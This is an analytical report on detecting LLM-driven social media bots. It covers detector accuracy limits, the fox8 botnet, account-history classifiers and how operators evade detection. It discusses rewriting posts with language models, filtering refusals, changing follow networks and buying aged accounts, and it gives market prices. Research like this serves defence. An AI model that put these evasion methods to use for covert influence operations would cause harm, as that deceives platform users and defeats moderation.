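Commercial detectors look stronger, but mostly on longer text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors, with an overall score of 0.982 compared with 0.909 for GPTZero. The ranking did not change when the researchers controlled for length, but this was a general comparison and doesn't show how well either product handles tweets. Pangram excludes posts of fewer than 50 words from its social media statistics because they are too short for its model to classify reliably. The GPTZero results from 2025 are therefore still more relevant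 to tweets than Pangram's higher score.

### The theoretical limit

Some of these failures might be unavoidable. If a model's posts had exactly the same distribution as human posts, no detector could tell them apart. The total variation distance (TV) between two sources of text is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between their probabilities of producing a text in that set. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when the sources never produce the same text.

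Take the set of texts that a detector flags. By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts in that set can exceed the share of human texts by at most TV, wherever the threshold lies. ROC-AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, so this rule caps the height of the curve at the false-positive rate plus TV, or at 1 if that is lower. The area under the highest permitted curve gives the limit:

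ROC-AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, no detector can exceed 0.595. With 0.5 the ceiling is 0.875, and with 0.9 it is 0.995.

Nobody knows the TV for real social media posts, so the formula, though certain, doesn't establish that detection is hopeless. Experiments can supply a minimum. The best-informed classifier was 71.6% accurate on equal numbers of human tweets and tweets from the private GPT-4o. Its recall was therefore 0.43 higher than its false-positive rate, which means the TV for those tweets must be at least 0.43, apart from sampling error. With a TV of 0.43 the ceiling is about 0.84, so GPTZero was reduced to guessing on those tweets because it had not learned the difference between the sources, not because the difference was too small to detect.

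### Averaging an account's posts

The limit for a single post also doesn't apply to a whole account, because weak evidence adds up across posts, as it did with the links in early bots' tweets.

Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for human and machine posts, with machine posts scoring 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. The ROC-AUC is then Φ(separation ÷ √2), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. One post gives Φ(0.21), or about 0.58, which is nearly useless. Averaging the scores of 50 independent posts leaves the gap between the means the same but divides the standard deviation by √50. The separation becomes 0.3 × √50, or about 2.1 standard deviations, and the ROC-AUC rises to Φ(1.5), or about 0.93.

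Posts from the same account are not independent. An LLM-driven account usually has the same model, persona and topics from one day to the next, so a detector that misses one of its posts will probably miss others for the same reason. People also have consistent habits. Someone who writes careful, formal English will look slightly machine-like in every post, and averaging the scores makes the mistake look more certain. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested for an effect of this kind with OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. The detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic, slightly more than the 1.5% it flagged from Reddit in general.

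Even weak dependence between an account's posts makes detection much less reliable. If the scores of any two posts from the same account have a correlation of 0.1, 50 posts provide only as much evidence as 50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 8.5, independent posts. The ROC-AUC in the example falls from 0.93 to 0.73, and adding more posts cannot raise it above 0.75. Mixed authorship also weakens the signal. If the model wrote only half of the account's posts, the average gap in scores halves, and 50 otherwise independent posts give an ROC-AUC of about 0.77.

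The results from Trokhymovych and colleagues fit this pattern. Averaging each user's scores improved Fast-DetectGPT from 0.68 to 0.80. Users in the dataset had about a dozen real messages each, and a rough calculation with the same formula suggests that averaging would have brought the figure above 0.9 if these messages had been independent. Averaging also raised the trained classifier from 0.969 to 0.993, and its best version to 0.989 on fox8. A detector that is mediocre on single posts can be very good on accounts if its errors vary from post to post.

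### Honest users of language models

A machine-text detector can show only that a model probably wrote an account's posts, and honest people use models too. A small business owner may use ChatGPT to polish announcements, and someone writing in a second language may use it to sound fluent. Covert operators can also post text that people wrote, like the copied articles in OpenAI's Russian case. So even a detector that is always right about the text will flag some honest accounts and miss some covert ones.

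The largest recent measurement of honest use comes from Pangram's browser extension, which scans posts as its users scroll past them. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that 13.8% of about a million posts came out as AI-generated between April and July 2026. A table that The Decoder reproduced gives the share of fully AI-generated posts on each platform:

| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
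|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

In Pangram's sample, 98.1% of Reddit replies were human-written. Pangram concluded that people are more willing to let AI write for them in professional settings, under their real names, than on casual or anonymous platforms. The posts sampled had reached people who had installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data. In *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that the true share of AI-written posts is probably higher, since such people tend to avoid AI content. He also put the false-positive rate at about one in 10,000.

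An open detector that Pangram helped to develop had a much higher false-positive rate on LinkedIn. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran it on 995,629 posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. It classed 23.2% of them as "AI-generated", but also 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT existed. If that false-positive rate still applied, about 18% of the recent posts were machine-written, or more if the detector missed some.

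Estimates of how many web pages contain AI text depend heavily on the method. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues, who used some of the same tools but corrected for detector errors and weighted their sample differently, put the figure for all languages at 24% in August. They found that AI text was more common in English, so including other languages doesn't explain their higher figure.

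Another complication is that people and models often write together. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that most non-commercial detectors had high false-positive rates on text of mixed authorship. Someone who asks a model to fix the grammar in every post could get the same average detector score as an account that a model runs.

Honest use of LLMs can severely reduce a text detector's precision. Suppose that 1% of a platform's accounts are covert and LLM-driven, and that 10% of the rest belong to honest people who post mainly machine-written text. A perfect machine-text detector would flag both groups, and only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be covert. If honest people who post mainly machine-written text held 1% of the other accounts instead, about half of the flagged accounts would be covert.

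Political discussion may be closer to the second case. La Cava and colleagues examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, counting only long texts that the detector scored as almost certainly machine-written. Machine-written comments peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers but never exceeded 1.3% in r/politics. On LinkedIn, the 20% of authors with the highest AI scores wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the 20% with the lowest scores. A run of machine-written posts is probably more suspicious in a political argument than in a LinkedIn feed. However, the Reddit figures are two years old and exclude short comments, which make up most political arguments there.

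## What happened when both kinds of detector met the fox8 botnet?

In 2023, Yang and Menczer tried both kinds of detector on the fox8 botnet, an early case of LLM-driven accounts operating in large numbers on a real platform. Botometer, which combines profile, network and content features, missed nearly all of the bots. A text classifier averaged over each account's posts did much better on a balanced dataset, but flagged 41% of a random sample of Twitter accounts. Both results are weaker evidence about behaviour and text in general than they seem.

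### How the bots gave themselves away

ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a stock reply containing the words "as an AI language model". Operators who posted the model's output without checking it sometimes posted these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Some bot-like accounts among them kept linking to the same three news sites. One site used the name of a real outlet, Fox 8, and the researchers named the botnet after it.

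Someone had registered all three sites within two days in February 2023 and hidden the owner's identity. The sites shared an IP address, took their articles from outlets such as Vox and Forbes, and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of the sites, and these accounts became the fox8 sample.

Every account in the sample had therefore posted the phrase at least once. The sample omits any bots in the same network that never made this mistake, as well as other botnets. In the hand-checked sample, 24 of 100 accounts were likely bots. If that share held for all 9,112 accounts, about 2,200 were bots, and roughly 1,000 of those did not belong to fox8.

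The bots' recent tweets included 1,205 of these slips. About 81% were refusals to write harmful or hateful content, and another 12% were apologies for something the model could not do, such as browse Twitter. Requests for abuse are the most likely to trigger a refusal, so these figures don't show that the operator mostly wanted abuse.

### Accounts that looked ordinary

On average, a fox8 bot had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted 150 tweets. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, although the websites they promoted had existed for only a few months. Yang and Menczer don't explain how the operator got such old accounts, but buying dormant ones would be an obvious way. An old account also looks less suspicious on any feature that divides activity by age. If a seven-year-old account posted all 150 of its tweets in the last ten weeks, it would be posting about twice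 a day, but its lifetime average would be one tweet every 17 days.

The bots mixed advertisements with other tweets. Only about 3% of their tweets, four or five for an average account, linked to the three websites. On average, 26% of their recent tweets were original posts, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. Many bots occasionally posted selfies, which the operator had taken from Instagram and other sites.

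To test detectors, Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent tweets from each bot and added 1,140 human accounts, 285 from each of four older research collections. The human tweets were written years before ChatGPT, so a language model is very unlikely to have produced them, but the bot and human halves of the dataset therefore come from different periods. The dataset, fox8-23, has since become a standard test for detectors of LLM-driven accounts.

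### Botometer's failure

By 2023 Botometer gave each account a score from 0 to 5. With a threshold of 2.5, its recall on the fox8 bots was close to zero. Its separate scores for particular types of bot did no better. Yang and Menczer were not surprised, because Botometer had been trained on bots that predated ChatGPT and the fox8 accounts behaved much more like people.

Trokhymovych and colleagues cite this case to support the claim that methods based on metadata and networks "are ineffective at detecting sophisticated bots that employ AI models". That goes well beyond the evidence. Botometer also uses features of the text, and Yang and Menczer did not test its profile and activity features separately. Botometer had already struggled with other unfamiliar bots, such as the Italian retweeters. Detectors can also be trained on fox8 accounts, as Wang and colleagues later did with TRACE-Bot.

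The measurement is also limited because recall at one threshold doesn't show how a detector ranks bots against humans. If the bots had typically scored 1.5 and humans 0.5, recall at 2.5 would still have been near zero, but a lower threshold would have separated the groups well. Yang and Menczer reported Botometer scores only for the bots. A fair comparison would also have needed new human accounts, because the ones in fox8-23 came from collections that researchers had used to train bot detectors.

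The result shows that an operator could run over a thousand LLM-driven accounts on Twitter that the best-known public bot detector would have classified as human at an ordinary threshold.

### Two machine-text detectors

Yang and Menczer next tried GPTZero and a classifier that OpenAI had released in January 2023. They removed retweets, tweets in other languages, links and the names of people being replied to, which left English text that the bots had supposedly written.

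GPTZero needed at least 250 characters, so the researchers joined each bot's tweets into longer passages. GPTZero gave every passage a near-zero probability of being machine-written. Its scores for individual sentences were also near zero, even in the tweets that contained ChatGPT's refusals.

OpenAI's classifier gave scores from 0 to 100, and OpenAI treated only those above 90 as signs of AI writing. Tweets joined into longer texts mostly scored near zero here as well. The public web page required at least 1,000 characters, but Yang and Menczer could submit single tweets through the interface behind it. Tweets containing ChatGPT's refusals then scored very high, while the bots' other tweets were spread over the whole range. Some of the low scores may be correct, since nobody knows whether ChatGPT wrote every tweet.

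The researchers then averaged the scores of each account's tweets. The bots had a mean of 57.7 (standard deviation 2.6), and the humans had a mean of 48.6 (standard deviation 9.7). A typical bot was therefore in the "unclear" range of OpenAI's scale, well below 90. But a threshold of 52.7, chosen to give the best result on this dataset, produced an F1 of 0.84.

An F1 of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging every account in a balanced dataset already gives 0.67. The averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the errors. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves, the threshold would catch about 97% of the fox8 bots and wrongly flag about 34% of the humans. Those rates give a precision of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.84, which matches the published figure, so the classifier probably did flag about a third of the humans.

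### The trial on random accounts

Yang and Menczer also tested the classifier outside the dataset. They selected 4,000 accounts whose tweets appeared in a random sample from one week in May 2023. Only 1,986 were still accessible and had posted at least one English tweet that was not a retweet, so the classifier could not assess about half of the sample.

The threshold of 52.7 flagged 815 of the 1,986 accounts, or 41%. The researchers believed that LLM-driven bots were still rare on Twitter, so nearly all of these flags were probably mistakes. They manually checked the profiles, timelines and contacts of the 250 highest-scoring accounts and looked for signs of coordination. Only a few accounts seemed suspicious, and the researchers could not be sure that even those involved a language model.

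The classifier's error rate may not have changed much, even though this result looks far worse than the F1 of 0.84. It had probably flagged about 34% of humans in fox8-23, and here it flagged 41% of a mostly human population. Very short tweets account for at least part of the difference. The scores of the 1,269 accounts with four or more usable tweets did not differ significantly from those of the humans in fox8-23. The larger change was in the base rate of bots. If 1% of the random accounts had been bots like fox8, the classifier would have caught about 19 of the 20, but they would have been among 815 flagged accounts.

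The manual check also can't show how many bots were in the sample. Fox8 bots had moderately high average scores, and about 95% of them would have scored between 52.5 and 63. Human scores varied much more, so the most extreme averages belonged mainly to people. If the random accounts varied about as much as the humans in fox8-23, the 250 highest scorers were above about 60, a score only around a fifth of fox8 bots would have reached. Any similar bots were more likely to be among the 565 flagged accounts that Yang and Menczer did not inspect.

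OpenAI had warned about most of these weaknesses. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the tool correctly labelled only 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test set, mislabelled 9% of human-written texts as AI-written, and was very unreliable below 1,000 characters. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### What did mark the accounts out

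The clearest sign was how the bots followed one another. The average bot had 74 followers, about 14 of them other fox8 bots, and the number of fox8 followers varied little from bot to bot, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the operator's software had made each bot follow others at random, the standard deviation would have been about 3.7. In real communities, a few popular accounts have many followers and most have few, so the bots' network looked much more like one assigned at random than one shaped by ordinary popularity.

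People interested in the same subject also talk to each other, so Yang and Menczer compared the bots with the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the phrase. The probability that a fox8 bot had replied to a particular other fox8 bot was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% for pairs in the comparison group. Retweets showed a similar pattern. The gap in replies was more than tenfold even though the comparison group probably contained some bots.

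The shared websites are weaker evidence than they seem. Yang and Menczer selected accounts that linked to those sites, so the accounts were bound to have them in common. The following and reply patterns don't have this problem, since neither was used to select the accounts.

Yang and Menczer also found that the bots' mixes of posts, replies and retweets varied less than those of humans. They suspected that a single program with fixed probabilities was choosing each bot's actions. Hendrix (2023), in *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT*, saw this as a hopeful sign for detection, describing it as an observable pattern in what the accounts did and when. But the single program was speculation, and Yang and Menczer did not analyse the timing of posts.

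The paper's figures also suggest that the bots' mixes of tweet types did not fall in a very narrow band. Each type's share of a bot's tweets had a standard deviation of 21 to 22 percentage points, compared with about 24 if the bots had been spread evenly over every possible mix. Some bots with very few tweets may have inflated the variation, but the mix alone would not have been much use for identifying a bot.

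A later analysis supports the same conclusion. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) wrote each account's actions as a string of letters, much like digital DNA, and used a second string to record what each post contained, such as plain text, a link, a hashtag or a picture. They cut the strings into sets of four actions and measured how far each set differed from everything the account had done before, on a scale from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (nothing in common).

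The distances for actions were similar for the fox8 bots and the humans, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. For content, the humans' distances were again mostly low, but the bots' extended much higher, so the bots changed the make-up of their posts more often. Digital DNA gave the opposite result for the Amazon botnet, where actions were more useful than content types, although the new method measures change within an account instead of comparing accounts. A detector that looked only for an unusually repetitive or erratic pattern of actions would probably have performed poorly on fox8.

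Yang and Menczer say in their abstract that the botnet can be detected through its coordination patterns, but they did not run a coordination detector. There is therefore no recall or false-positive rate to compare with the results for Botometer and the text classifiers. They also doubted that the approach would work on LLM-driven bots elsewhere. Researchers have to decide which similarities to look for, and a measure that is precise for one network may miss another. Another operator could use different websites for each group of bots, or leave the bots unconnected.

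### Better text detectors on the same bots

The weak results for text in 2023 were largely due to the detectors used. Trokhymovych and colleagues later tested several newer detectors on fox8-23, none of which had been trained on it. The table gives ROC-AUC for single posts and for scores averaged across each account's posts.

| Detector | Single posts | Account average |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.54 | 0.67 |
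| Binoculars | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Classifier using counts of linguistic features | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Best classifier trained on imitations of real users | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The means and standard deviations for OpenAI's classifier imply an account-level ROC-AUC of about 0.82, while the best newer classifier reached about 0.97 with 20 messages per account. Text-based detection therefore worked very well on this botnet, but only with suitable training and after averaging across each account's messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues did not repeat the trial on random accounts, so it is unclear how many real people their classifier would flag.

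Text can also separate the two halves of fox8-23 without revealing anything about machine authorship. In *POLAR*, Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to turn each account's posts into a single list of numbers. They measured whether this list was closer to a set of words about scams and finance or to a set about daily life. This comparison alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.961. Comparing news-report language with personal-experience language gave 0.950, and combining several comparisons did not improve the result.

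A person who tweets about cryptocurrency all day would presumably look like a bot on the scams-and-finance measure. A text classifier trained on fox8-23 could therefore score very well by learning the bots' topics, which would be of little use against accounts that argue about elections or electricity prices. The classifier that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained is less likely to have this problem. Its training data paired each real message with a machine-written one for the same point in the discussion, so it could not separate the two by subject alone.

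### One careless operator

Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" because other operators may be more careful. A simple keyword filter would have removed the refusals, and an operator running an open model without safeguards might never have received any. The refusals mattered much more for finding the botnet than for the detector results. The collected tweets included only about one refusal per bot, so removing them would hardly have changed an account's average score. Nobody would have known to test the accounts of a more careful operator using the same software, but Botometer and the text classifiers would probably have given them the same scores as fox8's.

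The text results may be less durable. Trokhymovych and colleagues caution that their success on fox8 may not extend to today's bots, since the data predates current models and the bots had revealed themselves. In their own dataset, every detector they tried was worse at identifying messages from the larger of two models. Messages were also harder to identify when the model was given examples of how the imitated user replied in similar conversations.

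Fox8 was also a commercial scheme, and its influence is uncertain. In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), Menczer writes that the bots tricked the platform's recommendation algorithm and gained significant numbers of followers. But the original study did not measure what the algorithm did, and the bots averaged only 74 followers each, about 14 of them other fox8 bots.

Researchers can no longer repeat the original comparison on new accounts. X ended free academic access to its data in 2023. According to the documentation for the *botometer* software package, the tool has supplied only stored scores since June 2024, calculated from data collected before June 2023.

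## Do account-history features hold up when posts are rewritten?

Yang and Menczer never tested Botometer's profile features separately, so its failure on fox8 doesn't show whether account history still works. Katyal tested account history separately on an older set of Twitter accounts. His account-history classifier beat his text classifier by a wide margin, and its score stayed the same when he made the bots' posts look more human. But the text classifier was weak, and the history score could not have changed because none of the history classifier's inputs come from posts. An operator might instead try to acquire a convincing history. Prices on account markets suggest that this costs far more than rewriting text, though a well-funded campaign could afford it.

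### History against text

Katyal asked how well a detector would work if language models made text useless as evidence.

Katyal trained three kinds of classifier on his 24 account-history features, his 12 text features and the two sets together. He used a random forest, logistic regression and gradient boosting. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, while gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. The table gives ROC-AUC from five-fold cross-validation on all 2,432 accounts. He did not report a gradient boosting result for text alone.

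| Classifier | Text | History | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.951 | 0.953 |
| Random forest | 0.830 | 0.977 | 0.981 |
| Gradient boosting | – | 0.975 | 0.977 |

He also trained the random forests on 70% of the accounts and counted their errors on the other 730. The forest trained on text missed 101 of the 314 bots and wrongly flagged 54 of the 416 humans. The one trained on history missed 37 bots and flagged 14 humans, and the one trained on both missed 32 bots and flagged 9 humans.

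Katyal concludes that account history alone is "statistically indistinguishable" from history combined with text, but his significance test found a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.008). The gap in ROC-AUC was tiny, at 0.0035, but adding even crude text features cut the errors from 51 to 41. False accusations fell from 14 to 9, a reduction that would matter on a platform where bots are rare.

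Katyal then removed one group of history features at a time and retrained the forest:

| Group removed | Features removed | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.981 |
| Account age and daily rates | 5 | 0.971 |
| Followers, accounts followed and their ratios | 5 | 0.975 |
| Profile completeness, including the verified badge | 6 | 0.980 |
| Structure of the handle and display name | 7 | 0.980 |
| Ratio of posts to likes | 1 | 0.983 |

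No group was essential, partly because the groups overlap. Follower counts affect both the daily rates and the follow ratios, so a forest that loses one group can recover much of the same information from another. Account age was the most useful single feature in the combined forest, even though removing age and daily rates caused only a small drop. The best text feature, the length of the sampled post, ranked 13th, behind 12 history features.

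Account-history features were somewhat less reliable for accounts with few posts. In the quarter of test accounts with the fewest posts, their ROC-AUC was 0.957, compared with 0.996 in the third quarter. But text did worse in every quarter, with ROC-AUCs from 0.782 to 0.909.

### Two simulated rewrites

Katyal simulated an operator who uses a language model, but did not use one in the simulation. In the milder test, a program edited the bots' posts to have about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts, and reduced capital letters and repeated punctuation. In the harsher test, Katyal left the posts unedited and replaced the bots' text features with values drawn from human accounts. Severity ranges from 0 (no changes) to 1 (the full treatment applied to every bot).

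| Severity | Text, posts edited | Text, features overwritten | Both, features overwritten | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| 0.25 | 0.830 | 0.784 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| 0.5 | 0.817 | 0.681 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| 0.75 | 0.813 | 0.618 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 0.785 | 0.466 | 0.978 | 0.981 |

Editing a post doesn't change an account's age, followers or handle, so the history score would have stayed the same after any edit. Katyal presents the constant score as evidence of robustness, but an operator trying to evade this classifier would change the account's history, and Katyal did not test that.

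The fall to 0.466 also results from the design. Once a bot's text features are random draws from human values, they contain no information about whether it is a bot, so a classifier that uses only those features should score about 0.5. With 314 bots and 416 humans, a guessing classifier's score would typically vary by about 0.02 in either direction, so 0.466 is compatible with guessing, although Katyal describes it as "well below chance".

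Katyal treats 0.785 and 0.466 as the ends of a range that contains the effect of a real language model. At best, this range applies only to his 12 features. About half of them come from the biography, which the milder test did not change, and none measures the style or meaning of a post. A language model that removed the hashtags might also introduce the predictable wording that machine-text detectors flag, which could make a bot easier to catch with a different text classifier.

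In the combined classifier, text features raised ROC-AUC by about 0.003 when the posts were unaltered and lowered it by about 0.003 when those features were worthless. A platform would therefore risk little by keeping text features, at least where account history is as informative as it was in this dataset.

### Famous humans and old bots

The 0.147 gap between history and text probably overstates history's advantage. As in Kudugunta and Ferrara's comparison, the history features covered years of activity, while the text features covered very little writing. A modern text model with fifty posts per account might have done much better, as newer detectors did on fox8.

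The human accounts in the dataset were also unusual. 46% had a verified badge, which Twitter at the time gave mainly to public figures, journalists and organisations, compared with 1% of the bots. Converted back from Katyal's logarithmic averages, a typical human account had about 9,800 followers and a typical bot about 175. Celebrities are easier to distinguish from bots than ordinary people with 80 followers are, and Katyal does not report separate scores for unverified humans.

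X began selling verification in late 2022, and Katyal warns that a current detector should rely less on the badge. Removing the badge would hardly have affected his classifier, because removing the whole profile-completeness group lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.001. But the data would still include the public figures, whose large followings make them easy to recognise as human.

The labels may also have inflated the results. Reviewers decided which accounts were bots by examining their profiles. If they took a default picture or a tiny following as a sign of automation, the history classifier partly learned to reproduce their reasoning, and its score would overstate how well it identifies accounts that software controls. The text classifier would have benefited less, since half of its evidence came from outside the profile.

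The data dates from 2017 and 2018 and contains no known LLM-driven accounts. A typical bot followed only about 18 other accounts, which seems unlikely for one meant to blend into a political community. Katyal could have tried his classifier on fox8-23, which was already available, but he writes that no public dataset of confirmed LLM-driven bots with manual labels existed.

Katyal checked the classifier on other accounts only once, using 100 from a newer collection, TwiBot-20, for which he had no labels. The classifier gave 16 of them a bot probability above 0.5. The highest scorers included accounts with long strings of digits in their handles and almost no followers, while the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal had one of the lowest scores. The classifier evidently recognised some obvious cases, but without labels Katyal could not measure its error rate.

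### Rewriting with real language models

In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) used language models both to detect bots and to disguise them. For detection, they further trained ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts from each of two Twitter collections. One version was trained only on profile data, another only on posts, and a third on both. The table gives each version's accuracy.

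| Collection | Profile data | Posts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 0.812 | 0.767 | 0.862 |
| TwiBot-22 | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.721 |

Profile data outperformed text by 4.5 percentage points on TwiBot-20 and did not outperform it on TwiBot-22. In Katyal's study, the random forest using account history was 16 points more accurate than the one using text. The datasets differ, so the text model may not account for all of the difference between these gaps, but the TwiBot results are good evidence that Katyal's large gap does not hold in general.

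To test whether LLMs could disguise bots, Feng and colleagues had ChatGPT and one of Meta's Llama models rewrite the posts of bots in the TwiBot-20 dataset. In further tests, the models also chose changes to the list of accounts each bot followed. GPT-4 judged that the rewritten posts generally kept the original content, so the models had not just removed whatever the bots were promoting. The table gives each detector's lowest accuracy under any version of these changes. A dash marks detectors that did not use the follow network.

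| Detector | Original bots | Posts rewritten | Follows changed, with or without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | 0.755 | 0.649 | – |
| BotRGCN, which uses the follow network | 0.737 | 0.702 | 0.571 |
| ChatGPT with profile data and posts | 0.862 | 0.835 | – |
| Vote of several ChatGPT detectors | 0.899 | 0.850 | 0.850 |

The paper calls the text-only classifier "BotPercent", which is the name of a detector that also uses profiles and networks. The label is almost certainly a mistake, because the classifier's starting scores exactly match those of a text-only RoBERTa model elsewhere in the paper.

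This classifier lost the most from rewriting, 10.6 points, while the detector that also had profile data lost less than 3. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, that detector's accuracy rose in two of four tests, to as much as 0.879. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models may recognise traces of their own writing. If so, an operator who rewrites posts with a popular model may add new clues while removing others.

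The text-only classifier's accuracy fell by 10.6 points when the bots' posts were rewritten, but its F1 fell only from 0.731 to 0.699. If the classifier had only missed more bots, its F1 would have fallen to about 0.56. Together, the published figures imply that it caught more bots than before and wrongly flagged many more humans. Feng and colleagues do not explain why rewriting the bots' posts would affect the results for humans, so their figures do not reliably measure how many bots the rewriting hid.

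BotRGCN lost much more accuracy when the bots changed whom they followed than when they changed what they wrote. The models did not alter creation dates or follower counts, which Feng and colleagues considered hard to manipulate this way. Like Katyal, they assumed without testing that account history is durable.

### What a convincing history costs

Only some of Katyal's features have the advantage claimed for account history, which is that it is slow to build while words are easy to change. Thirteen of the 24 describe profile completeness or the structure of names, and an operator can choose all of these except the old verified badge when opening an account. Software can also control how often the account posts and how many others it follows. Age and genuine followers are harder to obtain, because age takes time and followers depend on other people.

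An operator can get an old account by opening one and waiting. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020) describes how someone might create fake accounts, leave them idle and later sell them. The 575,000 dormant Facebook accounts that Meta discovered suggest that some account makers plan ahead on a large scale. Waiting costs little per account, but it doesn't help an operator who needs a network quickly.

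Operators can instead buy accounts. The University of Cambridge runs the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the price of the text-message codes that platforms require from new users. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. Countries with more codes in stock count for more in the average, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. These prices are for opening new accounts, which have no history.

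*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports prices for ready-made fake accounts, collected on three markets in 2025. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) covers asking prices for 38,253 accounts with a history on 11 open marketplaces. Old accounts with a gold badge, which X gives to organisations, are the most expensive. medienrauschen reports prices for these accounts that the security company CloudSEK found on criminal forums. TechRadar's *Fake and Stolen X Gold accounts for sale on the Dark Web* describes criminals taking over verified accounts by compromising their passwords.

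| What the buyer gets on X | Price each | Price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Code to verify a new account | $0.10 | $100 |
| Ready-made fake account | €0.013 | €13 |
| Account on an open marketplace (median asking price) | $17 | $17,000 |
| Gold-badge account over five years old | $1,200–2,000 | $1.2–2 million |

The ready-made accounts cost less than an average verification code, presumably because their makers use the cheapest phone numbers available. These numbers are often unreliable. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, one large vendor's codes worked only 21% of the time, though another's worked more than 90% of the time. At a 21% success rate, each working account would cost almost five times as much, but would still be very cheap.

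The price also depends on the country and platform. Across all platforms, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $0.26 in the United States. The Cambridge researchers attribute high prices to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. Japan's high prices do not necessarily protect Japanese users of Facebook or Instagram, because an operator can register an account in a cheaper country and use it elsewhere.

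The marketplace price suggests that an account's history is worth something, since the median account on X cost about 170 times as much as a code, but age doesn't explain all of that difference. Over 70% of the accounts whose creation dates Beluri and colleagues could see, across all platforms, were less than about three and a half years old. Buyers also pay for followers. The median X account with a visible profile had 2,752 followers, many more than the typical bot in Katyal's data. CloudSEK's prices combine age, a badge and sometimes a large audience, so they don't isolate the value of age either.

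A spammer who expects to lose accounts within weeks might not recover the $17,000 that a thousand of them cost, but a state-backed campaign could easily pay it. The real cost may be higher because bought accounts often fail. If only one in ten worked, as with the 10,000 that IntelEye bought, each usable account would cost $170 and a network of 1,000 would cost $170,000. That is a serious obstacle for a small operator but probably not for a government.

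Platforms can make account history even harder to acquire by removing fake accounts before they get old. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake likes, comments and other engagement, then checked the accounts that had delivered it. Within five weeks, X had removed 82% of them and TikTok only 4%. An operator can replace a fake account on X for just over a cent, but the replacement starts without any history. The argument that account history is hard to fake is therefore stronger on platforms that remove fake accounts quickly.

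A purchased account's history can also contain clues. Katyal's example is an account with six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messaging. A detector that examined the account's timeline could detect the change, but his own features would obscure it because they are mostly totals and lifetime averages. He leaves timeline-based detection for later work. It would also have to allow for people who return to an old account with new interests.

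Some sellers and buyers delete an account's old posts. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* describes fake accounts that attacked far-right French politicians, then deleted all their tweets and posed as an artificial intelligence company or laboratory. A buyer may also keep the previous owner's audience. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) identified YouTube channels that were repurposed after being advertised for sale and had more than 193 million subscribers in total.

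Account age is useful mainly against operators who are poor or in a hurry. Most of the fox8 bot accounts were over seven years old, while the average human account in Katyal's data was 6.6 years old. A detector that relied heavily on age would have rated those bots as more trustworthy.

### Bots that learn to avoid a detector

Activity is easier to change than account age, because an operator's software decides when an account posts and whom it follows. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied bots that had learned to change both their posting and their following. The data came from a five-day experiment on a mock social network with 80 bots and 225 recruited people, 86 of whom took part actively. The bots promoted views on topics such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food.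 Their controlling software had learned by trial and error to spread these views while avoiding detection by a random forest that used features such as posting frequency, follower growth and network position.

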